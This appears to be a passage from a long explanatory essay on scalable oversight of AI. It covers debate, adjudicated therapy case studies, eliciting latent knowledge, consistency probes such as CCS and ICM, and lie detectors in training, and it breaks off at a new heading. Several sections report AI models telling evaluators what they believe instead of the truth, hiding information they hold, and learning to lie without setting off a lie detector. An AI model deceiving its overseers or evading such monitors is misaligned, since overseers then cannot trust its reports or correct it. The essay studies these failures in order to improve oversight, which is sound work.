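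In the interview with 80,000 Hours, Irving said that none of the scalable oversight methods in use definitely works at scale, and that nobody can prove they would work even in a simplified mathematical setting. Irving also thought that AI companies should already be slowing down. Resolution plans to use theory and small experiments to find out which obstacles will matter for more capable systems and which training methods overcome them.

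So the two disagree at least over whether people can develop better methods, and their disagreement did not narrow to a small point that the audience could check. Yudkowsky's claim is a forecast about how institutions would cope with systems that do not yet exist. A listener could check statements about past experiments, but would then have to use their own judgment to decide how much those statements support the forecast.

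### Debating why the user left

Suppose the user lets two AIs read their work messages and emails. Alice defends the sentence about the colleague and the brother, and Bob argues that the user left because they were bored.

Bob first denies that anyone at work compared the user with the colleague. Alice quotes a message in which the manager told the user to follow the colleague's way of running her accounts. The judge reads it and accepts the point. Bob then shows a job application from January and notes that the colleague started in March. Alice replies with a December announcement that the colleague would be joining the team. The judge compares the three dates. The application no longer counts strongly against Alice's explanation, but it doesn't support it either.

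Next Alice quotes a message the user sent a friend the night before resigning, which said they could not sit through another sales ranking with the colleague in the room. Bob agrees that the message is genuine but argues that the ranking was only the last annoyance, since the user had been complaining about repetitive work for a year. The message fits both explanations. The AIs now disagree about whether the user would have stayed if the colleague had never come.

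They can split this question further into whether the user would have put up with the work without the ranking, and whether the user would have accepted another job anyway. Both smaller questions are still about what would have happened in a year that never took place.

| Disputed point | What the judge can examine | What is left to judgment |
|---|---|---|
| The manager compared the two | The manager's message | Very little |
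| The user knew about the colleague before applying elsewhere | The announcement and the application | Whether the user read the announcement |
| The user dreaded the ranking | The message to the friend | Whether they meant it literally |
| The user would have stayed without the colleague | Nothing that decides it | Almost everything |
| Someone compared the user with their brother | A letter or school report, if one survives | How to read it |
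| The childhood comparisons caused the later fear | Nothing that decides it | Almost everything |

In the prime-counting game, each round leaves the judge with an easier question. In this debate, the easy questions are settled first, because neither AI gains by denying a message that the judge can read, and the judge is left with the question they are least able to answer. Alice wins if the judge tends to favor explanations that involve childhood.

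The debate would still expose an invented quotation or a wrong date, and it would force Alice to address the complaints about boredom, which a single AI could have left out. But it would not stop Alice from listing twenty small signs of rivalry, none of them decisive. Irving and colleagues say that debate can handle many pieces of evidence if they simply add up, but may not work otherwise. Signs of rivalry don't simply add up, since five messages from the same bad week may be little stronger evidence than one. The same difficulty affects AI-written safety assessments.

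Bob might do better to argue that the messages do not show why the user left. Irving and colleagues recommend that judges reward a debater who admits ignorance and successfully defends that position. Alice would then have to find evidence that fits fear of comparison better than boredom, and the judge would only have to decide whether the messages contain any. That still takes judgment, but the judge can read the messages.

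Irving and colleagues see a risk that the AIs will plead ignorance too often or too rarely. If they pleaded ignorance about everything, debate would be useless, but developers would notice. Developers might not notice if Alice should have admitted ignorance and Bob could not prove it. Judges may also find "nobody can tell from this" an unsatisfying answer to a personal question. If they reward it less often than a confident explanation, both AIs will learn to name a motive.

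## Psychotherapy cases argued before judges

Courts regularly have to decide what caused an event that nobody can repeat. The two AIs debating the resignation ended up with the same kind of question. In 1986 the psychologist D. B. Bromley proposed that researchers evaluate therapy cases much as courts evaluate lawsuits. The reasoning, as Miller (2011) summarizes it in *Real Clinical Trials (RCT1)*, is that a clinician, like a lawyer, wants to know what happened in one particular case and cannot re-create it in an experiment. Several groups have since had people argue over individual clients before judges or jurors, usually about whether the client improved and whether therapy was the cause.

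A randomized trial can show that a therapy helps clients on average, but any one client in the treated group may have improved for another reason, such as a new job. *Hermeneutic Single Case Efficacy Design* (Elliott, 2002) therefore sets out a method for judging whether therapy helped an individual client. "Hermeneutic" here means the researcher interprets a large body of evidence instead of running an experiment.

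### From case record to verdict

The researcher first assembles a "rich case record" that includes background facts, standard questionnaires from the beginning and end of therapy, and the therapist's notes or recordings. Each week the client rates how distressing their main problems are, and after each session they write down what helped. In a longer interview, preferably with someone other than the therapist, the client describes what has changed and rates how likely each change would have been without therapy.

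In the 2002 version, a single researcher weighed the evidence for and against therapy as the cause of a client's change. Elliott explains in a later overview, also called *Hermeneutic Single-Case Efficacy Design*, that the separate briefs and judges were added afterward. An affirmative side now has to present at least two kinds of evidence that therapy caused the change. For example, a problem that had lasted for years may ease during therapy, or a problem may improve the week after the client discusses it. A skeptic side has to consider eight other explanations for the change.

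| Rival explanation | What the skeptic looks for |
|---|---|
| Trivial or negative change | Changes the client calls unimportant, or signs of getting worse |
| Statistical error | A shift no larger than the questionnaire's normal fluctuation |
| A wish to please | Vague praise for the therapist or researcher |
| Expectation | Stock phrases such as "someone to talk to" |
| Self-correction | A recent problem that was likely to pass, or self-help begun before therapy |
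| Outside events | A new job or relationship |
| Biological causes | New medication, or recovery from an illness |
| Effects of the research | A client who benefits from the research interviews themselves |

The first four explanations imply that the client did not really improve, and the last four that something other than therapy was responsible.

In the procedure described in *Developing the Adjudicated Case Study Method* (Stephen and Elliott, 2011), the affirmative side submits its brief first because it has the burden of proof. The skeptic side then submits its own. Each side rebuts the other and writes a closing summary, and the skeptic side always goes last. Judges then decide whether the client changed substantially and whether therapy was largely responsible. They should accept a claim only if they are more than 80% sure of it. Stephen and Elliott consider "more likely than not"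 too lenient for decisions about individual clients and "beyond a reasonable doubt", which they put at 95%, too strict.

The method uses a similar figure for questionnaires. Elliott counts a change as reliable if measurement error alone would produce one that large less than 20% of the time. With three questionnaires, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%. Elliott therefore normally requires a reliable change on two of the three, which measurement error alone would produce only about 10% of the time.

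When a questionnaire with a 20% error rate flags a client as changed, we can be less than 80% sure that the client has changed, although Stephen and Elliott treat error rates and levels of certainty as interchangeable. Suppose 30 of 100 clients have changed, and the questionnaire detects 24 of them (80%) but also wrongly flags 14 of the other 70 (20%). Only 24 of the 38 flagged clients, or 63%, have changed.

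### Paul, the first example

Elliott first applied the method to Paul, a depressed man of 49 whose mother, father and brother had died in quick succession ten years earlier. After 39 sessions, Paul said he was calmer and more hopeful. Elliott concluded that therapy had helped, with support from Paul's own efforts and events outside therapy.

Elliott had looked for five kinds of evidence in favor of therapy and found three, all based on Paul's own reports. Paul credited therapy with the change, the sessions he had rated most helpful often dealt with grief, and his ratings of long-standing problems had improved. Elliott looked for the other two kinds by comparing what happened in therapy with the weekly ratings, but found little. Of 63 correlations between the therapist's use of the method and changes in Paul's ratings, two were statistically significant, fewer than the roughly three expected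 by chance. Paul's ratings also worsened after helpful sessions almost as often as they improved.

Some of the evidence could support either side. Apart from three erratic weeks, the largest drop in Paul's distress came after the first session. Elliott cited this early change in a long-standing problem as evidence in favor of therapy, but also thought it came too soon for therapy to have had much effect, and noted that Paul had just talked to a friend with similar losses. By the end of therapy, only one of three questionnaires showed reliable improvement. Six months later all three did, but by then Paul had survived a life-threatening illness, which he said had given him a greater appreciation of what was important.

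### The man with a fear of bridges

*An adjudicated hermeneutic single-case efficacy design study of experiential therapy for panic/phobia* (Elliott, Partyka and colleagues, 2009) introduced opposing teams and independent judges. The client, called George, was a 61-year-old man with panic attacks and a phobia of bridges. He received 23 sessions of a therapy that focuses on emotions. One team argued that he had changed and that therapy was responsible, and the other argued against this. Three judges with different theoretical orientations ruled for the first team.

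*Hermeneutic Single Case Efficacy Design*, a systematic review of such studies (Benelli, De Carlo and colleagues, 2015), gives more detail on George's case. George had answered a newspaper advertisement and was diagnosed through two long interviews. Each team had two members, and the evidence they shared included his weekly ratings, his notes on helpful events, and questionnaires and interviews from after sessions 10, 20 and 23. Both teams, especially the skeptics, felt uncomfortable arguing for only one side, so each examined the evidence for and against therapy.

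The judges, well-known psychotherapy researchers, objected that the questions forced them into either-or answers. Later studies therefore asked whether the client had changed "substantially" and let judges answer with a probability from 0 to 100%. A further revision separated the amount of change from the judge's certainty, since a judge may be 95% sure that a client improved slightly.

The judges were independent of one another, but Elliott was involved at almost every stage. Elliott was George's therapist and had helped create the type of therapy being examined. Elliott also helped assemble the record, reviewed the affirmative team's brief and rebuttal, and chose the judges. The researchers published the record, arguments and judges' opinions online so that readers could reach their own verdict. This is a safeguard, but readers can examine only what the researchers collected.

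The researchers also checked the verdicts against follow-up data from 6, 18 and 24 months after therapy. Such data can show whether an improvement lasted. But if George had still been crossing bridges calmly two years later, that would not have shown whether therapy, practice or something else had cured his fear.

### Juries without lawyers, and a live hearing

*The "Research Jury" Method* (Bohart, Tallman and colleagues, 2011) describes a procedure in which jurors read a case study and decide for themselves, with nobody arguing for either side, whether the client changed and whether therapy contributed. They can use a list of 56 criteria to weigh the evidence. Three of the researchers served as the jury for a client called Jane. She and her therapist had each kept a diary about their ten sessions. Stephen and Elliott point out that the jurors saw only excerpts from the diaries. The two also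 found that the jurors' notes differed widely in their criteria and in how far they focused on the two questions.

Miller's Panel of Psychological Inquiry is much closer to a trial. At its first full hearing, in 2008, four psychologists and a law professor spent five hours on the case of Anna, an 18-year-old student with a history of anxiety and self-harm. An advocate and a critic questioned her therapist and the therapist's supervisor. The advocate had the burden of proof, so the judges could reject a claim even if the critic offered nothing against it.

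| | Elliott's method | Research Jury | Panel of Inquiry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main evidence | Questionnaires, weekly ratings and interviews | A written case study | A written case study and live testimony |
| Who argues | Affirmative and skeptic sides, in writing | Nobody | An advocate and a critic, in person |
| The client's own words | A full interview | Diary excerpts, in Jane's case | A form and a piece of creative writing, in Anna's case |
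| Standard of proof | Over 80% | None stated | More likely than not, for three of the four main claims |

Anna did not testify. Her therapist thought any involvement would be too risky, partly because her father, a teacher, had used her as an example in front of his classes. Miller argues that a therapist can speak for a client, since American courts often admit statements patients make to a doctor when seeking care. But an admitted statement can still be false, and nobody could ask Anna what she had meant.

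The therapist had told the panel that Anna's self-harm relieved both numbness and excessive anxiety. One of the advocate's claims was that this interpretation was valid and critical to her growth, which combines a claim about truth with a claim about benefit. Stephen and Elliott note that the panel's report doesn't mention a standard of proof for this claim. Unlike the resignation, the self-harm had happened many times, so if Anna had rated her tension before and after past episodes, those ratings could have provided evidence for or against the interpretation.

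Miller suggests that such panels might have done much to resolve the dispute over recovered memories. This seems optimistic, since the jury in *Ramona v. Isabella* heard both sides and was still unsure whether the abuse had happened. Arguments can show that a therapist used poor methods, but they can't make up for the lack of a witness to the events.

Researchers have continued to use both methods. *The Adjudicated Case Study Method, Part 2* (Fishman, 2021) describes a panel on "Ronan", a two-year-old with autism whose play-based treatment departed from the dominant behavioral approach. One claim before its three judges was that the treatment would probably help at least some other children, which is hard to establish from one child. In *What Can We Learn About Therapeutic Change From Case History Data?* (2021), Bohart and two students served as the jury in the case of a couple in therapy,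 using videos of five sessions.

### How often therapy won, and who was judging

Benelli and colleagues found 13 published studies that used Elliott's method. They classify the outcome of each case rather than counting wins for each side. Eight outcomes were good or effective, one was moderately effective, and four were mixed or unclear. Two to four outside judges decided the case in ten studies, and the researchers decided it themselves in the other three. In one study, the therapist who treated the client also wrote both sides' arguments and delivered the verdict.

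Only five of the 13 studies had different people argue the two sides. In the rest, the same person or team usually wrote both, so a weak skeptic brief might mean only that its writer had not tried hard. Researchers' loyalties are a related concern, since Elliott was an author of six of the studies and another researcher, Widdowson, wrote or audited five more. Proponents reply that researchers should declare their loyalties and recruit judges from different schools of therapy, or students who have not yet committed to one. This helps with bias in the judging, but the judges still depend on a record and briefs that other people prepared.

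Another objection is that researchers may selectively publish their successes. Two of the studies addressed this by choosing clients from an archive according to their questionnaire scores. Judges rated the outcome "unclear, low" for the client who had improved least and "clear good" for the one who had improved most. This suggests that the method does not produce a favourable verdict for every therapy. But it is a weak test of the verdicts' accuracy, because the questionnaire scores were also part of the evidence.

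Researchers also have some freedom in how they weigh conflicting evidence. One study suggested giving priority to whichever source best fits the philosophy of the therapy. Under that rule, a therapist who values clients' own accounts could discount a questionnaire that showed no change. Benelli and colleagues recommend explaining contradictions in follow-up evidence rather than favoring one source.

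There is little evidence about whether separate panels would reach the same verdict. The closest test came from Bohart, Berry and Wicks, in *Developing a Systematic Framework for Utilizing Discrete Types of Qualitative Data*. According to Fishman (2011), in *A Promising Strategy for Critically Evaluating Case Studies*, they gave Jane's case to two graduate students who had not seen it before, with the same questions and the 56 criteria. Stephen and Elliott call the results on agreement promising but partial, because the report lacked the detail needed to correct for chance. They added in 2011 that nobody had yet studied in detail how well judges agree in Elliott's own method. Benelli and colleagues suggest that judges might do better to deliver a joint verdict, as juries do. But a joint verdict would hide the judges' disagreements unless they first recorded their individual opinions.

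Even if the judges agreed perfectly, they could all be wrong. Bohart and colleagues reply that all science ultimately depends on people judging evidence, as in peer review. That is true, but other researchers can often repeat an experiment that reviewers have misjudged.

Randomized trials could provide a partial outside test. Suppose that 60% of treated clients in a trial improve, compared with 40% of those on a waiting list. If therapy prevented nobody from improving, about one in three of the treated clients who improved would not have done so without it. Judges could read the records of many of the treated clients who improved and estimate each client's chance of improving without therapy. If their estimates implied that 90% of these clients would not have improved without therapy, they would be giving it too much credit. Comparing the estimates with the trial results could expose this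 error, even though nobody knows the right answer for any individual client.

### What AI debate could borrow

In the digit and reading experiments on AI debate, the debaters chose much of what the judge saw. In Elliott's method, the researchers gather the record before the argument begins, and judges may be able to read all of it. That makes it harder to win with a misleading selection. But a complete record can be very long, and some researchers have left out parts of the client interviews for that reason.

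Another advantage is that an interviewer can ask the client about negative changes and about causes other than therapy. But the interview still has the weaknesses of personal validation. When Paul rated a change as "very unlikely without therapy", he was answering the kind of causal question that people often get wrong. Elliott trusts accounts more when they have specific details and unusual wording, but a sincere person can give a detailed and original explanation that is false.

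AI debaters may make better skeptics than humans. The critic in Anna's case did not want to seem to deny a fellow student's good work, and several judges wanted a tougher challenge. In some studies using Elliott's method, a supervisor edited the skeptic's brief to remove language that might make the client feel disbelieved. Such consideration for colleagues and clients is reasonable, but it can weaken the challenge. An AI trained to win has no colleague to protect, although what it says may still hurt the user.

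Judges in Elliott's method can also state how sure they are, whereas judges in the original debate protocol only pick a winner. A judge who is 55% sure that fear caused the resignation should not produce the same reward as one who is 95% sure.

The main difference is the question the judges are asked. The affirmative side can win by showing that therapy caused an improvement, even if the therapist's interpretations were false. An overseer who wants to know why the user left would have to ask the judges that directly.

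The list of rival explanations would still be useful. In an ordinary debate about the resignation, the judge might never hear about the commute if neither AI thought of it. A skeptic with a fixed list would have to ask about travel, health, family and other job offers. It would also have to consider whether the user would have left anyway and whether they accepted the AI's explanation just to be agreeable.

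Weekly ratings of the user's boredom and their dread of the sales ranking, kept for a year, would help too. If the dread had risen sharply when the colleague arrived and the user had begun applying for jobs two weeks later, the affirmative side would have a reasonable case. The skeptic would have one if boredom had been high all year and the dread had hardly changed. It is too late to collect these ratings for the job the user left, but the user could start keeping them in the next one.

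## Consistency and easy examples as substitutes for labels

A judge can weigh only the evidence that someone presents. An AI system that has read years of a user's messages may have learned more about the resignation than any judge will, and researchers want to extract this information without already knowing the answer. Some look for answers that are consistent with one another. Others train the model on easy questions, which people can label, and hope it will also answer the hard ones correctly.

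### The diamond and the camera

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) explains the problem with an imaginary vault. An AI protects a diamond by operating machinery too complicated for the owner to follow. It predicts what the vault's camera will show after each possible plan and carries out one whose predicted video looks good to people. But a plan that loses the diamond and tampers with the camera also looks good. To predict the video from the tampered camera, the AI must somehow have represented the tampering. This information is *latent*, meaning that it affects the AI's predictions but the owner cannot see it.

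More cameras would help until the AI found plans that fooled those too. Christiano and colleagues instead consider adding a "reporter", a part of the AI that answers questions such as whether the diamond is still there. The obvious way to train the reporter is on scenes simple enough that people can be sure of the answer.

Two kinds of reporter would do equally well in that training. The *direct translator* puts what the AI has worked out into human language. The *human simulator* reports what a person watching the video would believe. The two give the same answers wherever people judge correctly. They differ only when the video is misleading, which is when the owner most needs the truth. If the training labels contain human mistakes, the human simulator scores higher because it reproduces them.

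The direct translator may also be harder to learn. If the AI represents the vault as the positions of countless particles, finding the diamond among them could take more work than copying how a person reasons from a picture. Christiano and colleagues considered penalizing reporters that are complicated or slow, but found cases where each penalty might fail. They were reasoning theoretically about worst cases, so their argument shows that the human simulator is possible, but not that it is likely.

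Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) proved formal versions of the argument in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They call an answer truthful if it is correct, and honest if it is the one the AI considers most probable. If the evaluator's mistakes during training follow a pattern that the AI can learn, every AI that performs as well as possible on the training objective will say what the evaluator believes. An AI may also learn to do this when the feedback is perfect. For example, if an engineer labels every training program correctly but would miss a subtle bug in some other program, the AI may learn either to recognize correct code or to predict the engineer's verdict.

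This second result assumes that training does not favor any one AI over others that perform equally well. It does not establish how often training produces the wrong one, or rule out methods that examine a model's internal workings as well as its answers.

### Contrast-Consistent Search

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) proposed such a method, Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*. A language model turns text into long lists of numbers called *activations*. A *probe* is a small formula that converts activations into a score, such as the probability that a statement is true. Researchers usually fit a probe to statements they have already labeled. CCS needs no labels because it relies on the fact that a clear-cut statement and its negation cannot both be true.

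The method first answers each question both ways, as in "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No", and records the model's activations for each version. It subtracts the average activations of all the "Yes" versions from each "Yes" version, and does the same for "No", so that the probe can't simply detect the last word. It then adjusts the probe to make the following loss as small as possible, averaged over all the questions:

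L = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + [min(p⁺, p⁻)]²

Here p⁺ and p⁻ are the probabilities that the probe gives to the "Yes" and "No" versions. The first term is zero when they add up to one. The second penalizes a probe for giving both versions 50%. Scores of 0.9 and 0.2 produce a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, whereas 0.5 and 0.5 produce 0.25. Scores of 0.99 and 0.01 produce a loss of only 0.0001, but so do 0.01 and 0.99, which give the opposite answer.

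Across ten sets of questions, CCS was right 71.2% of the time on average, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers. When Burns and colleagues put several wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt, one model's accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, but the accuracy of CCS did not fall. The model's activations therefore contained correct information that its answers no longer reflected.

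The weakness is that many properties besides truth also produce consistent pairs of scores. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that a probe can achieve a perfect loss by tracking any yes-or-no property of the questions. For example, a probe could give "Yes" a score of 1 and "No" a score of 0 for every question that mentions a brother, and do the reverse for all other questions. Its loss would be zero, even though its scores would not depend on which answers are true.

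The proof shows that such probes exist, and experiments show that training can find them. Farquhar and colleagues added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of movie reviews. Probes that had told positive reviews from negative ones now did no better than chance, and many sorted the reviews by the added word instead. In another test, the prompt described an expert named Alice, whom everyone copies, and gave her opinion of each review, which was chosen at random. The probes learned to predict Alice's opinion, much as a human simulator would.

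### Internal Coherence Maximization

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, use a stronger kind of consistency. Their method, Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), asks how well the labels of many different examples fit together. It searches for the set of labels with the highest score

U = αP − I

P measures how well the model can predict each label from all the other labeled examples. I counts contradictions, such as marking two different answers to the same sum as correct, and α sets the balance between P and I. Without I, marking every example "true" could earn a high score, since every label would then be easy to predict.

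Trying every combination of labels would take far too long, so the search starts with about eight random labels. It then repeatedly picks an example, gives it the label that the others make most likely, and repairs any contradictions. It keeps a change that raises the score and occasionally keeps one that lowers it, especially early on, so it can escape a bad start. Developers can then train the model on the finished labels.

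The table gives the accuracy of models trained this way. The supplied labels are correct reference labels, except on the helpfulness task, where they are individual human annotators' judgments.

| Task | CCS | Training on ICM labels | Training on supplied labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this solution to a math problem correct? | 67.0% | 77.0% | 78.1% |
| Is this answer true or a common misconception? | 63.0% | 90.9% | 92.0% |
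| Which reply is more helpful and harmless? | 53.0% | 68.0% | 65.5% |
| Which of two blog posts did a man write? | Not reported | 79.7% | 80.5% |

The last task is the most relevant to oversight, because people are bad at it. Five annotators produced perfectly consistent labels but were right on only 60% of the test questions. A model trained on their labels would have learned many of their mistakes, while ICM drew out an ability the model already had.

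Wen and colleagues also used ICM to train a reward model and then an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. The assistant did about as well overall as one trained with human labels, scoring higher on chat and safety and lower on mathematics and code. Another reward model assigned those scores, so they are weaker evidence than a comparison with correct answers.

ICM fails when nothing the model has learned singles out the concept that the developers want. Wen and colleagues invented a preference for poems that mention the sun, then used ICM to label the better poem in each pair. It did no better than chance, since the model had no way to learn of this preference. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion in theory, that such methods succeed when the original model is already a good approximation of the process that produced the data. Training data contains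 a great deal of correct arithmetic. It also contains many explanations of why people leave jobs, but few that anyone has verified, so the most coherent labels may reflect popular ideas about motives.

### Learning from weak teachers and easy questions

People can often provide some labels, even if these are flawed or cover only easy cases. In 2023, OpenAI researchers tested *weak-to-strong* training, using a weak model in place of human supervisors. They trained GPT-4 on labels from a model about as capable as GPT-2. GPT-4 outperformed its teacher, and when training also rewarded confidence in its own answers, it came close to GPT-3.5 on language tasks. In 2024, Peter Hase and colleagues studied *easy-to-hard* training, in which a model is trained on easy questions and tested on hard ones. They reported that these models often did about as well as models trained on hard questions.

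Both results suggest that labels can help a model use an ability it already has, without teaching it the whole task. But a strong model has read so much human writing that it may imitate human mistakes more easily than a small model's. If it is trained on people's flawed judgments about motives, it could learn those flaws very well. Easy cases may also differ from hard ones in ways other than difficulty. Someone who resigned because the office moved 300 miles away probably said so, and a model trained on such cases could learn to repeat the stated reason.

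In early 2026, researchers in the Anthropic Fellows Program and their colleagues published a study showing that easy examples sometimes generalize surprisingly far, but not reliably.

### Harder tests

Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, argue that earlier tests were too favorable because the questions usually had no feature more prominent than truth, the true and false examples were evenly balanced, and every question had an answer. They removed each of these advantages in turn, using Llama 3.1 models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model).

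The study compared several methods, the simplest of which was to ask the model directly whether a claim is true. In *bootstrapped few-shot prompting*, the model labels some examples, then labels again with those labeled examples in its prompt, and repeats this for several rounds. This produces labels about as accurate as ICM's with much less computation, so the study used it in place of ICM. The study also tested three probes: CCS, a simpler one that follows the main direction in which the paired activations differ, and an easy-to-hard probe trained only on statements that one number is larger than another. Probes and prompts that used the correct labels showed what was achievable.

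The first challenge was a prominent feature unrelated to truth. The models had to choose the correct one of two solutions to a grade-school math problem after reading that a professor favored one of them. The professor's choice was random, but including it lowered most methods' accuracy by more than 10 percentage points. Adding punctuation to one solution usually changed accuracy by less than 5 points, and changing its tense by less than 2, perhaps because these features are less prominent to the models.

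The methods had more trouble with real statements. In one collection, each political claim had a label for factual accuracy and an uncorrelated label for left- or right-wing leaning. When the prompt asked whether a claim was accurate, nearly every method gave answers that matched the claims' political leaning better than their accuracy. Similarly, when the prompt asked whether online comments were sexually explicit, most methods tracked the comments' toxicity at least as closely as their explicitness. Although the developers had clearly stated which property they wanted, the methods mostly found the more prominent one.

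The second challenge was unbalanced data. A company looking for sabotage by an AI agent would have thousands of harmless examples and few harmful ones, perhaps none. Canavan and colleagues used sequences of ten computer commands, some of which downloaded and ran dummy malware. They measured how often a method gave a safe sequence a better score than a malicious one, where 50% is chance. When at least 99% of the training examples were safe, only one method exceeded 75%. The probe trained only on comparing numbers reached 87% with the larger model, but just 67% with the smaller one. It was not trained on the commands, so their imbalance could not affect it.

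Imbalanced training sets did not always hurt performance. On the math problems, CCS and the simpler probe did at least as well when every training solution was wrong as when half were, but much worse when every solution was right. Canavan and colleagues had expected both cases to be difficult, so a developer could hardly have predicted which unlabeled set would work.

### Confident answers to questions without one

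The third challenge is the closest to the job example. Canavan and colleagues mixed solutions to math problems with political claims about what ought to happen, such as that the law should treat the right to bear arms as a basic part of personal liberty. They had a model rewrite the claims as answers to questions, so that they matched the format of the math problems and nobody could objectively mark them correct or incorrect. A good method would give correct solutions a very high truth score, wrong solutions a very low one, and the political claims something in between.

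They measured this with *relative confidence*:

relative confidence = ½ Var(G) / Var(X)

Var is the variance, a measure of how widely scores are spread. G is the set of scores for the math solutions, and X is an equal mixture of the math and political scores. If half the math solutions score 0.9, the other half score 0.1, and every political claim scores 0.5, relative confidence is 1. If the political claims also split evenly between 0.9 and 0.1, relative confidence falls to 0.5, which means the method is as confident about the political claims as about the math solutions.

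Every method that worked without labels for these questions scored below 0.6, even those that ranked a correct solution above a wrong one more than 80% of the time. Someone who tested those methods only on arithmetic would have found them fairly good and had no warning that they treated political opinions in the same way.

Some methods score low because they spread the political claims widely, as if some were plainly true and others plainly false. CCS partly learned to tell mathematics from politics, which also lowered its score by putting the two kinds of claim in separate groups. Canavan and colleagues acknowledge that this mixture of topics is unrealistic and made that mistake easier.

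Bootstrapped prompting failed in the first way. It ended up marking every politically liberal answer as correct, according to the researchers' post about the study, *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026). This probably happened because the model leaned slightly toward liberal claims in the first round. Those labels became the examples for the next round, and the model inferred a rule from them that it followed more strictly each time.

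The political labels were highly consistent. None contradicted another, and half of them would have been enough to predict the rest. But a model with the opposite initial leaning might have marked every conservative answer correct just as consistently. A high consistency score can therefore mean that a method has found the truth or that it has turned a mild bias into a rule.

The models contained information that could have helped. A probe trained on correct math labels and on labels of 0.5 for the political claims handled both kinds of question well. But someone first had to identify the questions that had no answer. With claims about motives, deciding which have an answer is a large part of the problem.

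Canavan and colleagues also tested two possible improvements. The first was to combine up to 256 probes, since one of the other features may be right when the most prominent one is wrong. The second was to combine unlabeled hard examples with labeled easy ones, so that the easy labels would rule out irrelevant features. Some combinations helped, but no method worked reliably on all three challenges. Combining probes, for example, prevented errors caused by political leaning on the factual claims, but not the confusion between explicit and toxic comments.

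The study used older models that answered without reasoning, and it left out methods that retrain the whole model, including weak-to-strong training. Newer models may do better. But developers would want these methods mainly for questions they have no labels for, and Canavan and colleagues warn that a failure on such questions could go unnoticed until it caused serious harm.

### Lie detectors in training

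The methods so far are meant to find the right answer. A lie detector has the narrower task of flagging deceptive answers. *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (Cundy and Gleave, 2025) proposed using one during training, and found that this could produce either an honest model or one that lies without setting off the detector. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2026), from the research organization FAR.AI, then tested the method on models with up to 405 billion parameters.

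Developers first train a probe on a small set of answers labeled truthful or deceptive. They then collect preferences between pairs of answers, and the probe flags suspicious answers. An expensive, reliable reviewer judges the flagged answers, and a cheap reviewer who is easily fooled judges the rest. The experiment simulated both reviewers with fixed rewards of 1 for a truthful answer, 2 for a lie the probe missed and −1 for a lie it caught. With these rewards, a reviewer prefers an undetected lie to the truth about 73% of the time, but a detected lie only about 12% of the time.

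With a detector set to catch 99% of the lies in the data, undetected lies made up 34% of the answers from the smallest trained model and 14% of those from the largest. The decline is encouraging, because a more capable model might have been better at exploiting the detector's weaknesses. But if the detector had still caught 99% of lies, undetected lies would have made up at most 1% of answers, even from a model that lied every time. The trained models' lies were therefore much harder to detect than those in the original data.

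A detector can also raise too many false alarms on unfamiliar material. According to Hollinsworth and colleagues, a detector set to catch 90% of lies flagged 0.3% of a Llama model's honest answers when it was trained on the same kind of conversation, while detectors trained on other kinds of data flagged 3.7% to 14%. For a Qwen model, detectors trained on other kinds of data flagged 43% to 67%. At the higher rates, the expensive reviewer would have to read so many honest answers that the method would save little. A detector trained on lies about company records might do no better on conversations about a user's childhood.

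In these experiments, a lie is an answer that contradicts information in the conversation. In one example, the model's instructions mention that an app recommended unsuitable content to children, but the model tells the chief financial officer that nothing unusual has happened. Anyone who read the instructions could catch this lie without a probe. The results therefore provide little evidence about lies that only the model's activations could reveal.

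Even a perfect lie detector would not detect an honest mistake. In an example from Friedl and colleagues, an AI answers questions about the weather from a station's measurements. If the wind gauge jams at zero and the AI doesn't know about the fault, "there is no wind" is an honest answer but may be false. They prove that honest answers are true when an AI is capable enough and has enough information to work out the answer, but for many claims about a person's motives, nobody has that much information.

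### What a model might know about the resignation

The AI in the vault represents the tampering because it can't predict the video otherwise. A language model learns mainly by predicting text, so it will tend to represent whatever helps it do that. After reading the user's messages, it may well represent that the user finds the work dull or is likely to complain on the day of the sales ranking. It might even have inferred from the manager's emails that the user was about to be dismissed. If it then told the user a gentler story about a brother because raters prefer such stories, it would be hiding information it had, and a good elicitation method could reveal that information.

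Whether the user would have stayed without the colleague, by contrast, leaves little trace in any text, so the model can predict text without representing the answer. Representing how people usually explain a resignation, including what this user would say about it, does help the model predict text. A probe could easily detect that explanation and output it as the reason, as Farquhar's probes output Alice's opinion.

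Christiano and colleagues limited their problem to questions with an unambiguous answer for anyone who understood what was happening. In one of their borderline cases, an AI explains flu by viruses, but the people questioning it believe in miasma, or bad air. It is unclear what an honest answer to "Was there miasma at the party?" would be. "Was it really about your brother?" may be a similar question, because the model might represent many small influences on the user's behavior, none of which corresponds to "the reason".

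An honest answer could mislead even if there was a single reason. Suppose the model gives fear of comparison a probability of 40%, boredom 35% and the commute 25%. "Fear of comparison" is the honest answer by Friedl and colleagues' definition because it is the most probable, but it is more likely to be wrong than right. An overseer should therefore ask for the probabilities and allow "I don't know" as an answer.

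Consistency is still useful for finding faults. If the AI says that the user resigned because of the colleague, and in a separate conversation says that the user would have resigned at the same time without her, at least one answer needs explaining. An overseer can run many such checks without knowing why anyone resigned. But an AI that passes them all may be telling the same false story every time.

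The third challenge also suggests a test that doesn't require knowing the true motives. Researchers could mix complete resignation files with files stripped of everything but a name and a leaving date. The method should report much lower confidence for the stripped files. If it reports the same confidence that fear of comparison caused those resignations, its confidence about the complete files deserves little trust either.

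## Scoring reports by how well they predict other reports

Consistency checks compare one model's answers with each other. An overseer can also put the same question to several respondents, either people or AI systems, and score each answer against the others. Economists studied how to score unverifiable answers before AI companies did, because websites, journals and employers often pay for opinions that nobody can check. Their methods give respondents a reason to report what they believe, though those beliefs may still be wrong.

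### Paying for a prediction instead of a match

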